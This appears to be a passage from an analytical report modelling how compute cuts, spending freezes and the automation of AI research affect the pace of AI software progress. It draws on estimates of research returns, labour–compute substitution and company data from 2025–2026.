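Right after a tenfold cut, the developer adds effective compute at a tenth of the old rate. Progress then partly recovers, because software keeps improving. We can measure the recovery by comparing how long two developers take to pass through the same levels of capability, one with constant compute and one with k times less. The second takes N times as long, where N is the slowdown.

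The second developer uses 1/k as much compute per year for N times as long, or N/k as much in total. Its software has to be k/N times as efficient to reach the same effective compute.

That software also has to come from less research. If research effort changes with compute to the power λ, the cut divides it by k^λ. And since ideas get harder to find, having software that is k/N times as efficient divides the growth rate of software by another (k/N)^β, as in the equation behind the proportional model. Together these two effects have to account for the whole slowdown:

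N = k^λ × (k/N)^β

Collecting the terms in N gives

N = k^((λ+β)/(1+β))

With k = 10, λ = 0.5 and β = 1.25, the exponent is 1.75/2.25, or 0.78, and N is 6.0. At any given capability, the developer with less compute needs software that is 1.7 times as efficient. Its research effort is lower by a factor of 3.2, and further improvements are 1.9 times harder to find. Multiplying these two factors gives 6.

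The formula also gives sensible results at the extremes. If β is very large, software can hardly improve, so the developer has to make up for the missing compute with time, and progress is 10 times slower. If β is zero, ideas never get harder to find, and progress slows only by the same factor as research effort, 3.2. In the independent model, both λ and β are zero and N is 1. The cut then causes a single delay that lasts until software is 10 times as efficient. At 3x a year, this takes just over two years, after which progress returns to its pace before the cut.

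The value of λ matters more for a cut than for a freeze, where it mattered little and affected only how soon software progress slowed. If λ/β is 0.67, as in the proportional model, a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of 5.2 with λ = 0.5 and by a factor of 10 with λ = 1. In the simulation, most of the uncertainty comes from the present speed of software progress. The other important input is how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute, which is estimated by polling AI researchers. The timing of the cut matters less. If it comes two years before AI can take over all coding, the median slowdown is by a factor of about 5.

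The model treats AI development as one endless training run that a developer can always continue. But a new capability may require a new architecture, which the developer would have to train from scratch with a tenth of the compute, and that would make the real slowdown larger. The slowdown could also be smaller, because the model shrinks experiments, AI researchers and final runs by the same proportion, and a developer could probably do better by protecting the most valuable use. The developer could also copy rivals that had kept their compute. The formula also assumes that λ stays the same over a tenfold range, which nobody has tested.

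In the AI Futures Model, with one forecaster's settings, stopping all growth in training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delays the automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. This makes the wait from the start of the freeze about four times as long, similar to the long-run slowdown in the proportional model, although this freeze also rules out gains from better chips. If the freeze starts in 2029, the wait grows only from 1.2 years to 2.2, because the freeze has less time to slow software progress before coding is automated.

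### When better software supplies more researchers

Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a developer with fixed compute can still add researchers. More efficient software lets it run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and they improve the software further.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run an AI workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. OpenAI can generate an estimated 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day, and dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's.

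Whether progress then speeds up depends on a race between the growing workforce and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency A, we can put A in place of research effort in the earlier equation:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Here λ is the return on research labour, not on experiment compute. The ratio λ/β is the return to software research, r. Each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues take from recent estimates. The first three rows use β = 1, and the last uses their values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

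| Return to software research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 75 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 25 months |
| 1.39 | 0.76 times | 17 months |

By the end of the last row's scenario, software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what is now a year of progress would take about five weeks. The acceleration can't last forever. Chan and colleagues expect physical and computational limits to push r below 1 eventually, and Forethought also assumes that returns get worse as software approaches those limits.

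A flat budget is more favourable than fixed compute, because chips keep getting better. If the number of AI researchers grows with both compute and software, software settles at a growth rate of

r / (1 − r) × (growth rate of compute)

as long as r is below 1. Without the feedback, it would be only r times the growth rate of compute. With r = 0.67 and price-performance improving 1.49x a year, software improves about 2.2x a year and effective compute doubles every 7 months. In the proportional model, with the same ratio but no AI researchers, it doubled every 12.5 months. With r = 0.8 it would double about every 4 months. AI researchers could therefore cancel much of the slowdown from a flat budget without setting off an explosion, provided that they don't run short of experiments.

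### The evidence on returns

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that r is probably above 1, because software in several fields has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a classifier at a fixed accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting people who published papers in each area, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work contributed to the progress.

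A more serious problem is that compute was growing quickly throughout the period these estimates cover. Larger runs may have produced some of the gains counted as the work of researchers, in which case r would be lower on a flat budget. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks the estimates make r too low by using too low a rate of software progress, but too high by ignoring training compute. He leans against an explosion because he expects compute to be a strong constraint, but he still sees about a 15% chance of a software gain as extreme as 100,000-fold in one year.

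The timing of the spending freeze may matter. Larger training runs make new methods useful, so Forethought suggests that there might be more improvements to find if an intelligence explosion starts from larger runs.

The estimates also use gains in training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently models run. A more capable model may do research that no number of weaker ones could do. Tadepalli therefore treats the two effects separately, with efficiency adding AI researchers and capability shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. Tadepalli's model leaves out limits on training and experiment compute, so it covers only whether AI can replace human labour.

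### Can researchers replace experiments?

Economists describe how well one input replaces another with a formula like this one, which gives labour and compute equal weight:

research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is positive, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for missing compute. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and each contributes little without the other. The table shows how research effort changes when a developer adds labour but keeps compute fixed.

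| Relationship | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (ρ = −0.4) | 2.4x | 4.9x |
| In between (ρ close to 0) | 3.2x | 32x |
| Substitutes (ρ = 0.4) | 4.1x | 206x |

In the first row, even unlimited labour would raise research effort only 5.7-fold. The three cases give fairly similar results with ten times the labour, but very different results with a thousand times, as automated research would provide. It will therefore be hard to tell the cases apart using data from companies that have added researchers gradually.

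In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, compute and labour came out as substitutes. In a second model, which accounted for the growth of the largest AI models and of the experiments needed to learn about them, they came out as complements. The result therefore depends on what counts as an experiment.

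The history of these companies gives some reason to doubt that total compute and labour are strong complements. Over the past decade, their compute has grown far more than their number of researchers. If each researcher could use only a fixed amount of compute, the companies should have idle chips by now, but researchers keep asking for more. This objection is weaker if the scarce input is experiments near the size of the largest run. The largest runs have also grown enormously, so the number of such experiments a company can run may hardly have changed.

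Much of the dispute is about whether better software reduces the compute needed for useful experiments. Eth and Davidson say it does, because a more efficient method lets a developer run the same experiment with less compute. Chan and colleagues say this doesn't help if useful experiments have to keep up with the largest training runs. The new method would let the largest run reach a higher capability, so the experiments would have to reach a higher capability too. In that case, they say, the limited data available suggest that a software explosion would be impossible.

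They consider the evidence mixed, since it isn't clear how much researchers can learn about large runs from small experiments. AIs doing the research might find better ways to extrapolate from them, but running those AIs would also use some of the chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

Training time is another limit. A large run can take three months or more, so a developer could hardly train a new generation from scratch every few weeks. It could keep improving an existing model with post-training instead, but nobody knows how much better the model would get.

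### What automated research contributed by 2026

AI already does much of the work inside the leading companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company used chatbots between 2023 and 2025 for tasks such as writing short pieces of code, which they copied into text editors. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that AI systems wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

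These are Anthropic's own figures, and the second relies on its own models' ratings of the work. Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. Code is only one input to research, and a company that can produce it almost for free will produce more of it, including code it wouldn't have paid a person to write.

OpenAI's spending has risen just as steeply. In a chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher there went from using almost no paid agent work in February 2026 to about $600 worth a day by late August, which would be $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Willison's best guess is that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending suggests that OpenAI finds the agents useful, but it doesn't show how much they add to progress.

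In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration without growth in compute or human labour. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic doesn't contradict this, because Anthropic's compute was growing at the same time.

Their test multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1:

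(return to research) × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from software)

They set the return to research at 1 because they assume software efficiency and research effort both grow 3x a year. They use 6.5 ECI points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of software efficiency. With these values, the feedback is strong enough if one more ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

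To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers. More recently, engineers at Anthropic said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below 15%.

The result depends heavily on how fast software is assumed to improve. If software improves 6x a year while research effort still grows 3x, the return to research is 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, the same as the estimated gain. If software improves 10x a year, the threshold would be 7%, below the estimated gain, so the feedback would already be strong enough.

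But the fourfold figure is probably much too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only 4.4% per point. Even that overstates the effect on research effort, since research needs more than labour. The conclusion seems reasonable for the period as a whole, though the gain per point could have risen recently. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the gain would have been 19% per point.

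Any acceleration may also be short-lived if AI improves only some parts of training. Suppose a run has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The whole run still needs about half as much compute as before, and further work on that part would save almost nothing. Similarly, code that already gets half of a chip's peak speed can at most double in speed.

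Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. Agents can make real contributions to research and still run out of improvements within their reach. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, giving six AI models up to $10,000 of compute and a version that people had already improved dozens of times. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. METR estimates that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

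METR (2026) calls the economics paper's calibration "very loose" and says that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming. Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. The economists found no public data on how much goes to those AI systems.
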